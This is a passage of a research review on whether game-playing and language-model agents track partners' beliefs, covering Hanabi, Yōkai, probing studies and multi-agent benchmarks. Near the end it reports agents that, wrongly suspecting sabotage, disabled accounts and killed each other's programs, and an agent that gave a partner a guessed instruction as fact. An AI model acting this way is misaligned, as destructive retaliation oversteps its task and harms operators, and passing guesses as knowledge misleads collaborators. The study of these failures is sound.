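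Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient method. Such a method adjusts a network in small steps so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. The network had no module for beliefs, and its training did not ask it to predict hidden cards or a partner's moves. The unusual ingredient was a large bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over actions:

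$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Researchers routinely add a small entropy bonus so that agents keep trying different actions. A larger bonus can also stop them from forming arbitrary conventions, as a small game shows. Alice and Bob choose at the same time and share the following reward.

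| | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Alice: B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Alice: C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, agents settle on either A or B by chance and score 2. When paired with a partner they did not train with, they score 2 if both settled on the same option and −2 if they did not, for an average of 0. Option C would give them 1 point with any partner.

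With an entropy bonus of weight α, an agent does best when it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected reward. Suppose Alice happens to start by choosing A 35% of the time, B 25% and C 40%. Bob's expected reward is then 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 1 for C. If α is 0.5, his best reply is to choose A 15 percentage points more often than B, up from Alice's 10. Her best reply to that is a gap of 28 points, and the pair drifts towards always choosing A. If α is 1.5, his gap is only 8 points and hers is then 6. The gap keeps shrinking until both agents choose A 29% of the time, B 29% and C 42%.

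That policy averages only 0.67 points because many of its choices are random. Forkel and colleagues therefore remove the randomness after training by making each agent take its most probable action. Both players then choose C and score 1, even if they come from different training runs. In the researchers' experiments with this game, agents stopped forming conventions at a weight between 1.0 and 1.2.

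They prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options, such as A and B, alike. The proof assumes that the policy is a table with an entry for every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Neural networks trained on sampled games meet neither condition, so the proof does not apply to them.

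The bonus must also reward only the randomness of the current choice. Some methods reward agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later, which can strengthen a convention. For example, if a score of 2 opened an extra round with ten meaningless options, agents could earn a larger entropy bonus by agreeing on A or B.

### How Other-Play compares

Other-Play also leads the two players to C, but it does so by changing the partner that each agent meets in training. It maximises

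$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\Big[J\big(\phi_1(\pi_1),\phi_2(\pi_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here J is the expected reward, and φ₁ and φ₂ are relabellings drawn at random, one for each player, from the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game's rules and rewards unchanged. In the small game, the only symmetries are leaving the labels alone and swapping A and B. Two agents that always choose A therefore fail to match in half their training games and average 0, while two that always choose C score 1 every time.

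Other-Play removes only conventions based on symmetries that its designers have listed. The entropy bonus needs no list, but it can rule out good plans that depend on precise play. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice loses 3 points instead of 5 for showing Bob the animal. With a suitable bonus, agents learned to show the animal and scored 7. When the penalty was 8 points, showing the animal was still the best plan that strangers could share, since it scored 2 points and ending the game scored 1. But with a bonus large enough to prevent conventions, Bob guessed too erratically for showing him the animal to be worth the penalty, so Alice learned to end the game.

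In Hanabi, the large bonus did little harm. The table compares a bonus weight of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players), using the same network design.

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
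| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. For two players, Ruhdorfer and colleagues cite a cross-play score of 24.47, slightly higher than the one in the table. Both two-player scores are higher than the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues got from their own version of off-belief learning, which does have a belief model.

Agents can therefore coordinate almost perfectly with separately trained partners without a purpose-built belief tracker. The networks may still have first-order beliefs, because their memory could have held an estimate of what a partner knew. But the theorem suggests a simpler reason for their success. If separate training runs arrive at nearly the same policy, a stranger behaves like the agent's training partner, and any rule that worked in training will work again. A high cross-play score is then no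 better evidence of first-order belief than a high self-play score.

### Yōkai

The same methods do much worse in Yōkai, the card game that Ruhdorfer and colleagues turned into a benchmark. In the smallest version, nine cards in three colours lie face down, and two players take three-part turns to try to gather each colour into one connected group.

1. The player looks at two cards without showing them to the partner.
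2. The player moves one card, keeping all the cards connected.
3. The player either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up on a card.

A hint card names one or two colours that the card beneath it might have, but the rules do not require it to be right. Once a card has a hint on it, nobody can move it or look at it. Instead of taking a turn, a player can end the game. If the colours are sorted, each hint card that is still face down earns 5 points, so a pair scores more by stopping early. A pair that uses all four hints correctly and never stops early scores only 4. If the colours are not sorted, the pair gets no points and may get a small penalty.

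Players can save time by learning from each other's moves. Suppose Alice remembers that one card is blue. Bob looks at that card and another one, then moves the blue card next to the other. Alice can infer that the second card is probably blue too, without using a turn to look at it.

The March 2026 version of the study gives the following average scores for two players and nine cards. The agents had a memory aid that kept showing them the colour of every card they had seen. The last column shows how often cross-play teams won after choosing to end a game early.

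| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Wins after ending early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 7.5 | 1.6 | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Off-belief level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 76% |
| Off-belief level 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 75% |
| Off-belief level 3 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 73% |
| Off-belief level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 78% |
| Off-belief level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 75% |

People averaged 5.7 without the memory aid, and they won every game they ended early. Their lead over Other-Play is uncertain because it is based on 25 games by five participants. Each pair also had a practice game before their five games together, so the partners had some chance to get used to each other. The memory aid makes a much bigger difference, since Other-Play agents without it scored 0.0, or 0.3 with a more powerful memory.

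Whether trained agents coordinate well with strangers therefore depends on the game and the number of players. With three players, agents given plain training scored 7.8 in self-play and 0.2 in cross-play. In the full 16-card game, agents failed even with their own training partners, so those results can't be used to judge how well they coordinate with strangers.

High-entropy training did better than Other-Play in Hanabi but worse in Yōkai. Forkel and colleagues found that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Yōkai disappeared only when the entropy bonus was so large that agents could no longer learn to play. Other-Play is also difficult to apply in Yōkai, which has more symmetries than Hanabi. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues shuffled only the colours, the agents scored 7.6 in self-play but 2.1 in cross-play. Rotating the board at random raised the cross-play score to 4.8, with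 or without the colour shuffling. Agents may have been relying on conventions such as gathering the first colour they find in a particular corner.

Such failures are not evidence that the agents lack first-order beliefs. An agent might track what its usual partner knows and then misjudge a stranger who sorts cards into a different corner. Success would be ambiguous too. A player who ends the game early only needs to know that the colours are sorted, which is a zero-order belief. She may have learned some of the colours from her partner's moves, but she doesn't need to know what he believes at that point. Ruhdorfer and colleagues nevertheless treat the rate of successful early endings as a sign of functional theory of mind.

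The August 2026 comparison of implementations by Wolski and colleagues suggests that the Yōkai result for Other-Play is not specific to one implementation. They trained each of 22 implementations eight times and discarded the 11 whose self-play scores were below 5. In one of the remaining implementations, three of the eight runs produced clearly weaker agents, so a study with only a few runs could easily have misjudged it.

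### When strangers have no convention to fall back on

Removing conventions can leave agents unable to coordinate with partners they didn't train with. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, from October 2026, illustrates this with a game in which two players must choose the same card out of five. They have seven steps to deliberate, but in the basic game neither can see what the other is considering. Agents given plain training score perfectly in self-play but at chance (20%) in cross-play, because each pair settles on its own card. Other-Play prevents pairs from settling on a particular card, and its agents score at chance even with their own training partners. High-entropy training also stays at chance in cross-play at every weight tested.

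The proposed solution, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner's network was focusing at the previous step. Training also rewards an agent for focusing on the object that its partner will focus on next. During training, the two agents see the cards in different orders and colours, as in Other-Play. MATE agents chose the same card 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Without the map or the training on objects, they fell to chance. When the two agents saw the cards in the same order and colours during training, self-play was perfect but cross-play fell to chance.

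During the game, these agents need information about an unfamiliar partner's focus, but they have no false beliefs about the cards to track, because both players can see all of them. The designers also supplied the map and trained the agents to use it, so the partner modelling did not develop by itself.

MATE has also been tried in a kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first carries. It scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 125 for high-entropy training and 117 for Other-Play, but the scores varied too much to show a clear lead. The second cook's inference is about the recipe, so it too could be entirely zero-order.

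### What probes have found in game-playing agents

Scores don't show whether agents form such beliefs, so researchers have examined the networks with linear probes. A probe predicts a given fact by multiplying each number that describes a network's internal activity by a learned weight and adding the results. If it predicts correctly in new games, the activity contains that information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

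Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of the card at each position on the Yōkai board. The probes beat chance in self-play and were less accurate in cross-play. The researchers suggest that belief representations become less accessible when agents play with unfamiliar partners. They call this a test of first-order belief, but in the terminology used here, an agent's information about a card's colour is a zero-order belief, and they did not probe for what the partner believed.

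The results for cards that the agent had not seen are more informative, because the memory aid put the other cards' colours in its input. Probes became better at reading the unseen colours as games went on, but they beat chance only for agents trained with off-belief learning or Other-Play. These agents had evidently inferred something about hidden cards. Part of the drop in cross-play may come from the probes, which were trained on self-play games. A network could hold the same information in a different form when a stranger's moves produce unfamiliar boards.

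An earlier study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks and probed their networks for other agents' intentions. The probes predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. They were more accurate on the network's first hidden layer than on its raw input, so the network had made the information easier to extract.

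Agents trained in the ordinary way had favourite landmarks, so a probe could do well by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the agents' order in every training episode. The favourites also made it harder for agents to work with unfamiliar partners. One agent went to the third landmark in 99% of successful games. When two partners with fixed destinations left that landmark free, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of games. When they left one of the others free, the team succeeded in only 2% or 5% of games, depending on the landmark. Shuffling fixed much of this problem.

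Every agent in this task could see all the positions, so an agent's likely destination could partly be inferred from those positions. The probes detected predictions of what other agents would do, not of what they believed. Matiisen and colleagues also did not alter the prediction inside the network to test whether the agent would move differently.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) provides better evidence that agents can learn about a particular partner. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained an agent with a memory to play the cooking game Overcooked with partners who were fast at some tasks and slow at others. The agent could decide which task its partner worked on. It had no special module for modelling the partner and received no reward for doing so.

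At the start of a game, probes could not predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory. They became more accurate as the agent gained experience with the partner, even if it had never met that partner in training. The agent also tended to give partners the task they were faster at. When Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent that could not assign tasks, probes predicted its partner's speed much less accurately.

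Training can thus produce a model of a partner when that model affects the reward. But a partner's speed at a task is an ability, not a belief, and an agent can estimate it by watching how quickly the partner works. An agent would need first-order beliefs only if its partners sometimes acted on mistaken information and its reward depended on anticipating their mistakes.

### What would count as evidence

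A probe that seems to detect a partner's beliefs may only be detecting the facts, so researchers would have to test it on a false belief. In the Hanabi finesse, Player 2 thinks the 2 in his hand is white, while Player 1 can see that it is red. If Player 1's network represents Player 2's belief, one probe should decode that belief as "white" and another should decode the card's actual color as "red". The belief probe should also be more accurate when applied to the network's internal activity than to its raw input, and it should work with partners unlike those in training.

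Researchers would then have to change the representation and see whether coordination changes. Suppose they altered Player 1's network to represent Player 2 as knowing that his card is red. If he knew this, he would have no reason to play it yet, and she would have no reason to rescue him by playing her newest card. If she stopped playing that card even though her own information about the red 2 had not changed, that would be good evidence that she had been using a first-order belief. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.

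Neither a decoded belief nor a changed action would be enough evidence of a belief alone, because the probe might find information that the network ignores, and a crude intervention might disrupt play for unrelated reasons. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes similar standards from the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, whose criteria for when an internal state counts as a belief are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

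### Belief and truth inside language models

Research on language models has come closer to meeting these standards, although mostly with questions about stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained one set of probes to detect whether it was true and another to detect whether Noor believed it.

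They probed the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. In Mistral-7B, many heads carried information about the truth. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same kind of separate probes to models that also process video. According to Steele and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that information about the truth appears in the earliest layers and information about a character's belief appears at intermediate depth.

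Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activity of selected heads in the direction that the probes associated with false statements the character believes. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about a character's belief.

| Model | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Correct in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
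| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, altered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random changes had almost no effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes the results as a sign that the represented beliefs affect behaviour. This seems reasonable for Mistral. The change made DeepSeek more likely to say that a character was mistaken, however, but barely improved its ability to tell the two versions of a story apart.

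*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model answers questions about a character's beliefs. In the stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to report what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on two stories and copied internal activity from one run into the other.

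Suppose the correct answer is "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. Copying activity from a late layer of the second run into the first changed the first answer to "tea", so that activity encoded the drink itself. Copying from somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", the drink in the first story that was in the same position as tea in the second. At that stage, the model apparently held a pointer to a place in the text, which it later used to look up the drink.

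When the text included a statement that one character could watch the other, the model formed another marker for this relation and used it to retrieve what the observed character had done. This resembles how Alice works out which cards Bob can see. Prakash and colleagues tested the mechanism on 80 stories at a time, using only stories the model had answered correctly, so their results describe how the model reaches correct answers but don't measure how often it does.

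Steele and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In several models with about 7 billion parameters, they located a small part of the activity that holds the colour for the answer. Replacing its contents changed answers about the real cup just as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A separate part of the activity, at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered with Anna's colour or the real one. A probe that detects "blue" in the first part therefore doesn't show whether blue is Anna's belief or the cup's real colour.

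A model can also fail to keep what one character knows separate from what another knows. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) asked Olmo2 13b about a character who always knows where an object is. The model's answers still changed depending on what the other character knew and whether the question used a verb such as "thinks".

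These interventions show that some language models represent a character's false belief separately from the truth and use it to answer questions. Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing action. They took the direction they had found with questions about belief and applied it to questions about what a mistaken character would do next, and Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. But the model was still predicting someone else's behaviour, and had no partner to help or action of its own to choose.

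## Language-model agents: stating a partner's belief and acting on it

The language models in those experiments answered questions about characters in stories. An agent that works with partners has to use such answers to decide whom to tell, what to ask and when to act. It also has to notice when it lacks a fact itself, or it may pass a guess on to its partners as knowledge.

### Guessing instead of declining

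The AA-Omniscience benchmark asks language models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reports late October 2026 rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

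The rate means little without the model's accuracy, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. A model that answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest gives 295 wrong answers. A model that answers only 200 correctly gives about as many wrong answers at a rate of 37%. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scores accuracy and this rate separately and gives accuracy twice the weight. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, so a model can be highly accurate relative to others and still answer most of the questions it should decline.

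The rate is ambiguous evidence of self-knowledge. A model that guesses often may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, or it may be able to tell and answer anyway, like a student in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. The model's confidence in each answer would help to separate these cases. If confidence were much lower for the wrong answers, the model would have the information but not be using it. A low rate is also ambiguous because declining can be a learned response to certain kinds of question, as it can be in animals that decline a difficult task. AA-Omniscience also tests general knowledge of the world, and a model that guesses about history might still recognise that it can't see into a cupboard.

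### Saying and doing

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2025) argued that most tests measure literal theory of mind, the ability to say what another believes, when they should measure functional theory of mind, the ability to act suitably on that belief. For example, Alice shows literal theory of mind if she correctly answers no when asked whether Bob knows that he holds the red 5, and functional theory of mind if she warns him before he discards it.

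An agent's ability to state its partner's belief does not guarantee that it will act on that belief, or the reverse. Alice might correctly say what Bob believes and then use the team's last token on a hint other than the warning he needs, or she might warn him only because she follows a rule about 5s.

*SimpleToM*, by Gu and colleagues, tested for a similar gap using stories. Juneja and colleagues describe its result as a stark difference between inferring a mental state when asked and applying it unprompted. For example, a model might correctly say that Noor, the barista from the earlier example, doesn't know about the almond milk, and then predict that she will warn a customer about nuts. Here too, though, the model only answers questions about a story and has no partner whose success depends on it.

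### Explaining hints in Hanabi

In LLM-Hanabi, Liang and colleagues had 14 models play 30 to 50 five-player games each, apparently with copies of one model in every seat. For each hint, another language model gave one score out of 10 for how closely the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's stated reason, and another for how closely it matched the hinter's prediction. All 14 models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how others would interpret them.

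They did not play well. The highest average game score was DeepSeek-R1's 30.00 on a 100-point scale. Hanabi has only 25 points, and each model's best and worst scores are multiples of 4, so one Hanabi point counts as 4 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.5 out of 25. GPT-4.1 averaged about 7.1, and Llama-3.1-8B less than 1. Even the weakest five-player agent in Fuchs and colleagues' comparison averaged 15.

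Across the 14 models, game scores correlated at 0.76 with reading hints and 0.58 with predicting interpretations. Liang and colleagues conclude from this difference that interpreting a partner matters more. But with only 14 data points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and from 0.07 to 0.85 for the second. They overlap so much that we can't tell from this study which skill matters more.

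General ability could explain both correlations. A more capable model counts cards more accurately, breaks fewer rules and writes clearer explanations, and any of these could raise both its game score and its theory-of-mind scores. Some pairs of models also go against the trend. Llama-3.3-70B scored higher than Qwen3-30b for reading hints (82 to 73) and for predicting interpretations (70 to 54), but it averaged only 1.8 Hanabi points, compared with 4.9 for Qwen. A better test would check whether a single model makes better plays after hints it interprets correctly than after hints it misreads.

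Using a model as the judge is a further weakness because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the scores depend on that model's own reasoning. The judge also compares only what the players wrote, and a player's stated reason may not be what produced the hint. A vague statement such as "to help the team play safely" would match nearly any interpretation. Copies of one model may agree because they tend to write the same things, without either having worked out what the other was thinking.

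### Household tasks with private facts

EnactToM, the benchmark of household tasks with private information and limited messages, measures both kinds of theory of mind on the same tasks. Two to four agents tidy a simulated house, and some are not allowed to enter certain rooms. A program searches for a plan to check that each goal is achievable. It treats "B knows that the bowl is on the table" as an ordinary fact and each message as an action that uses up part of the message budget. Juneja and colleagues also had agents try each task with everyone's private facts revealed, and rejected the tasks that the agents still failed.

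The team completes a task if every object ends up in the right place and state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what a teammate knows, such as what state the teammate thinks the fridge is in. Seven models each attempted every task in a standard set and a hard set three times. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: beliefs stated | Hard: task completed | Hard: beliefs stated |
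|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the models answered the belief questions correctly 45% of the time. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

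On the standard set, however, the two averages are almost the same, and Gemini-Pro and Gemini-Flash did better at completing tasks than at answering questions. Task completion fell from 19% on the standard set to 5% on the hard one, while success on the belief questions more than doubled. The gap between them therefore depends heavily on which tasks the generator produced. The two percentages are also hard to compare directly, because an agent might correctly guess whether a teammate thinks the fridge is open, whereas completing a task takes a long series of correct moves.

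The hard tasks were hard by design. The generator works from example tasks, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. The results therefore don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary collaboration. This objection is limited, though, because the generated tasks were new, and the Gemini models, o3 and Kimi did just as badly even though they weren't used to choose the examples.

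The zero is less informative than it looks, because a zero is nearly certain when the averages are this low. If Gemini-Pro completes 6.7% of attempts and all tasks are equally hard, its chance of three successes in a row on one task is about 0.03%. The sample also appears to be smaller than the stated 150 tasks per set. Nearly all the percentages and error margins fit 40 tasks with three attempts each, and a model that could reliably complete 7% of those 40 tasks might still have scored zero. For three of the seven models, some attempts never ran because of technical problems, and these counted as failures.

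The goals nest "knows" one to three levels deep, and a manual check confirmed the depth in 49 of 50 tasks. Models were unreliable at every depth, including depth 1, where an agent only has to learn a fact, so depth of nesting does not explain the difficulty either. But task completion depends only on the physical part of the goal. The nested part is used for questions afterwards, so a team can complete a depth-3 task without any agent reasoning three levels deep.

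### Two failures from the audit

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts by hand and attributed 37 to agents mishandling who knew what. In one, a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Only Agent 0 knew this, and it could not enter the kitchen. It worked on other jobs in the early turns and told nobody. On turn 5, Agent 1 guessed and told Agent 2 to put the frame on cabinet 40. Agent 2 did so on turn 10, and Agent 1 used its remaining message to confirm that everything was done. Agent 0 finally named the right cabinet on turn 16, too late for the frame to be moved.

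The audit blames Agent 0 for failing to foresee that its partners would guess. That is a plausible first-order failure, though Agent 0 may have known that they lacked the fact and put off telling them. Agent 1 made a more basic mistake, in zero-order reasoning. It did not know which cabinet was right but gave an instruction as if it did. This is much like a confident wrong answer to a factual question, except that it also misled a partner.

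In another failed attempt, Agent 1 opened a fridge on turn 3 and never mentioned it, even when it sent everyone a list of the objects it had found on turn 19. The audit classifies this as a failure to distinguish "the fridge is open" from "my partners know that the fridge is open". But the scoring rule required only that the fridge be in the correct state, which it was. Agent 1's silence could have made a belief question harder for its teammates, but it could not by itself have made the team fail the task. In the same message, Agent 1 noted that the team still needed to find a bottle, which may be closer to the real reason for the failure.

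### What happens when the beliefs are supplied

An agent can fail because it misjudges what its partner knows, or because it judges correctly but plans badly. Telling the agent what its partner believes helps to distinguish these causes. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models this information for household chores and calendar scheduling. The most recent models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The study did not include the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

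In a simple example, A, B and C want to meet for an hour, and all three believe that everyone is free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then tells only A that he can't make 14:00, and C tells only A that she can't make 15:00. If each proposes the earliest time they think everyone can make, A should propose 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00. A model that answers 16:00 for all three gives the time that works but ignores that B and C each know only about their own conflict.

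In the household test, a model read a record of where each person had gone, what they had seen and which messages they had received. In separate requests, it stated what each person believed and chose the place where a given person thought an object was. It also directed the people in 40 full tasks. The "supplied" columns show its results when the prompt correctly stated the people's beliefs.

| Model | Beliefs stated correctly | Correct place chosen | Correct place, beliefs supplied | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, beliefs supplied |
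|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 88% | 100% | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99% | 86% | 100% | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 84% | 100% | 38 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 82% | 100% | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 73% | 99% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49% | 67% | 100% | 5 | 8 |

Gemini comes closest to having literal ability without using it. In 26 of the 218 situations, it stated every belief correctly in one request but chose the wrong place in another. It made no mistakes when the request included the beliefs, but choosing the place then takes little more than looking up an entry. Even when the request leaves the beliefs out, the question is still about what someone believes. The gap between stating beliefs and choosing places may partly reflect how the question was worded in the two requests.

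Claude made a different kind of error. It got 91% of entries correct when a person's belief matched reality, but only 48% when the person had no idea where an object was. Yin and colleagues interpret such errors as a form of the curse of knowledge, a failure to set aside the reader's own knowledge. Claude still completed 38 of the 40 tasks.

Three hand-written programs help to explain how it could. One directed people according to what they believed and completed 42 of the full set of 43 tasks. Another relied on the objects' true locations and completed only 13, because an instruction based on the correct location is not always useful to someone who lacks that information. The third sent people to look around first and completed 39. An agent that explores can therefore do almost as well as one that tracks people's beliefs, so a high completion rate is weak evidence of first-order belief.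 The smaller Qwen models failed for a more basic reason. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, never assigned anyone a job in 35 of its 40 attempts, whether or not it had the correct beliefs.

In the scheduling test, Claude had to plan the same five meetings for each of five people, at the lowest cost that person's information allowed. Across 91 stories, it correctly stated all 455 sets of beliefs but produced the best plan only 68% of the time. At least part of this gap reflects poor optimisation rather than a failure to act on known beliefs. In a matched set of 335 plans, supplying the beliefs as text raised the number of best plans only from 232 to 259, and supplying them as symbols raised it to 283. Many of the remaining plans were consistent with everything the person knew but cost more than necessary.

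The scheduling scores also measure perspective-taking less than they seem to. A planner that gave everyone the best plan for the real calendars would have been right in 466 of 485 cases. In the other 19, the best plan given the person's limited information was cheaper than any the real calendars allowed. Gemini found that plan in all 19, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each found it in 10.

### Four agents with one decisive fact each

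Agents in a team must decide for themselves what to share and when. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they have in common favour the worse option. Each agent also has facts that the others lack, and together these facts favour the better option. The agents discuss and then vote.

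In groups running Claude Mythos 5, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time. For Anthropic's other models, the rate was between 17% and 36%, close to the 31% expected if four agents voted at random and a tie counted as failure. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups' failures were not due to an inability to weigh the evidence.

The failure could still have several causes. An agent might not realise that the others lack its fact, which would be a first-order error. It might realise this but not see that the fact matters. Or it might share the fact but fail to persuade teammates who already agree with one another. The voting results don't show how often each happened. Success also doesn't require modelling anyone's knowledge, because agents that began by listing every fact they had would solve the problem.

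Anthropic concludes that all the models understand in the abstract that a consensus is not necessarily evidence, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". This resembles the household test, where Gemini had the ability and changing the request was enough to bring it out.

In another of the experiments, agents did form a view of what others were thinking, but it was wrong. Three agents had to convert the same software to three different programming languages, and none knew about the others at first. When their work kept disappearing, they assumed deliberate sabotage and retaliated by disabling accounts and killing one another's programs. Some eventually recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. This happened in most runs with Claude Mythos 5, and 98% of that model's runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force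 or never settled. The agents had misjudged the others' intentions, which they could have asked about.

Identical agents also tend to make identical choices. In an early version of a task to build a computer game, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Mu and colleagues' paired agents got stuck for a similar reason. A better account of what the other agents knew would not have helped in either case.

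### When the information was already there

Agents that work for different people also have to reconcile competing requests. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams in which each agent served one user. They tested five models (Qwen3.8-max, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), though not all in every setting. On average, the teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

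In one setting, agents at a fully booked clinic had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several phone calls, sometimes to different agents. In those scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of patients, compared with 85% for an Opus 5 coordinator.

Among the patients whom the Opus 5 teams failed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them by its last action, so poor information sharing does not fully explain the failures. Often the handling agent booked a later day because it would not displace a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 had more trouble gathering the facts, since one agent had them all in only 47% of its failures.

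New instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Three sets of instructions worked about equally well, and all three included a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits. Most of Opus 5's failures therefore seem to have come from a wrong priority. Opus 5 teams even did better when their agents could not message each other and had only shared notes and the calendar.

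In a second setting, personal assistants placed a shared order, such as a group meal, and one user had a special request. The assistants sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. The agent honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had received it before ordering, and 19% to 36% of the time when it had not.

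Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed. A plain rerun succeeded in 46% of cases with Opus 5, and a version that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages succeeded in 73%. An agent could get the same result without the block by considering that others may know something it doesn't, which requires only that it recognize its own ignorance. The sender could also have checked that its message had arrived, since a recipient doesn't necessarily know about a request that was sent. Neither omission explains the cases in which the agent had read the request and ignored it.

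In a third setting, teams of agents shared a computing budget, and many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first improved results at every team size. A lead changes who is responsible for deciding, so this improvement is not evidence that the agents had misjudged what their teammates knew.

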